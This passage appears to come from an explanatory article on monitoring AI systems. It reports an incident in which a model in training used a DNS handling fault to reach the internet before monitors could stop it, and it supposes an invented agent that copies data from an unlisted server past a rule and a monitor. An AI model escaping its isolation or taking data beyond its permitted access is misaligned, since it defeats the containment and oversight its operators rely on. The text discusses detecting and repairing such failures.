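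OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. An early alert also doesn't guarantee the right response, as the June alert showed.

An incident in September is somewhat better evidence, because nobody had prepared it as a test and people responded while the training run was still going. A model used a fault in the handling of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the model had already got out, so the monitoring limited the isolation failure but could not prevent it. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training for 11 days.

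Suppose that, four months after the invented agent goes on sale, a log shows it copying a price list from a supplier's unlisted server. Nobody is hurt and the list has nothing to do with biology, but the owner should still reopen the stolen-protocol entry, because the download got past the rule that the 60% estimate depends on. The owner should find out why the monitor missed the download and replay the session after the repair. Testers who know about the repair should also try to get around it, because the agent in the recording can't adapt to it.
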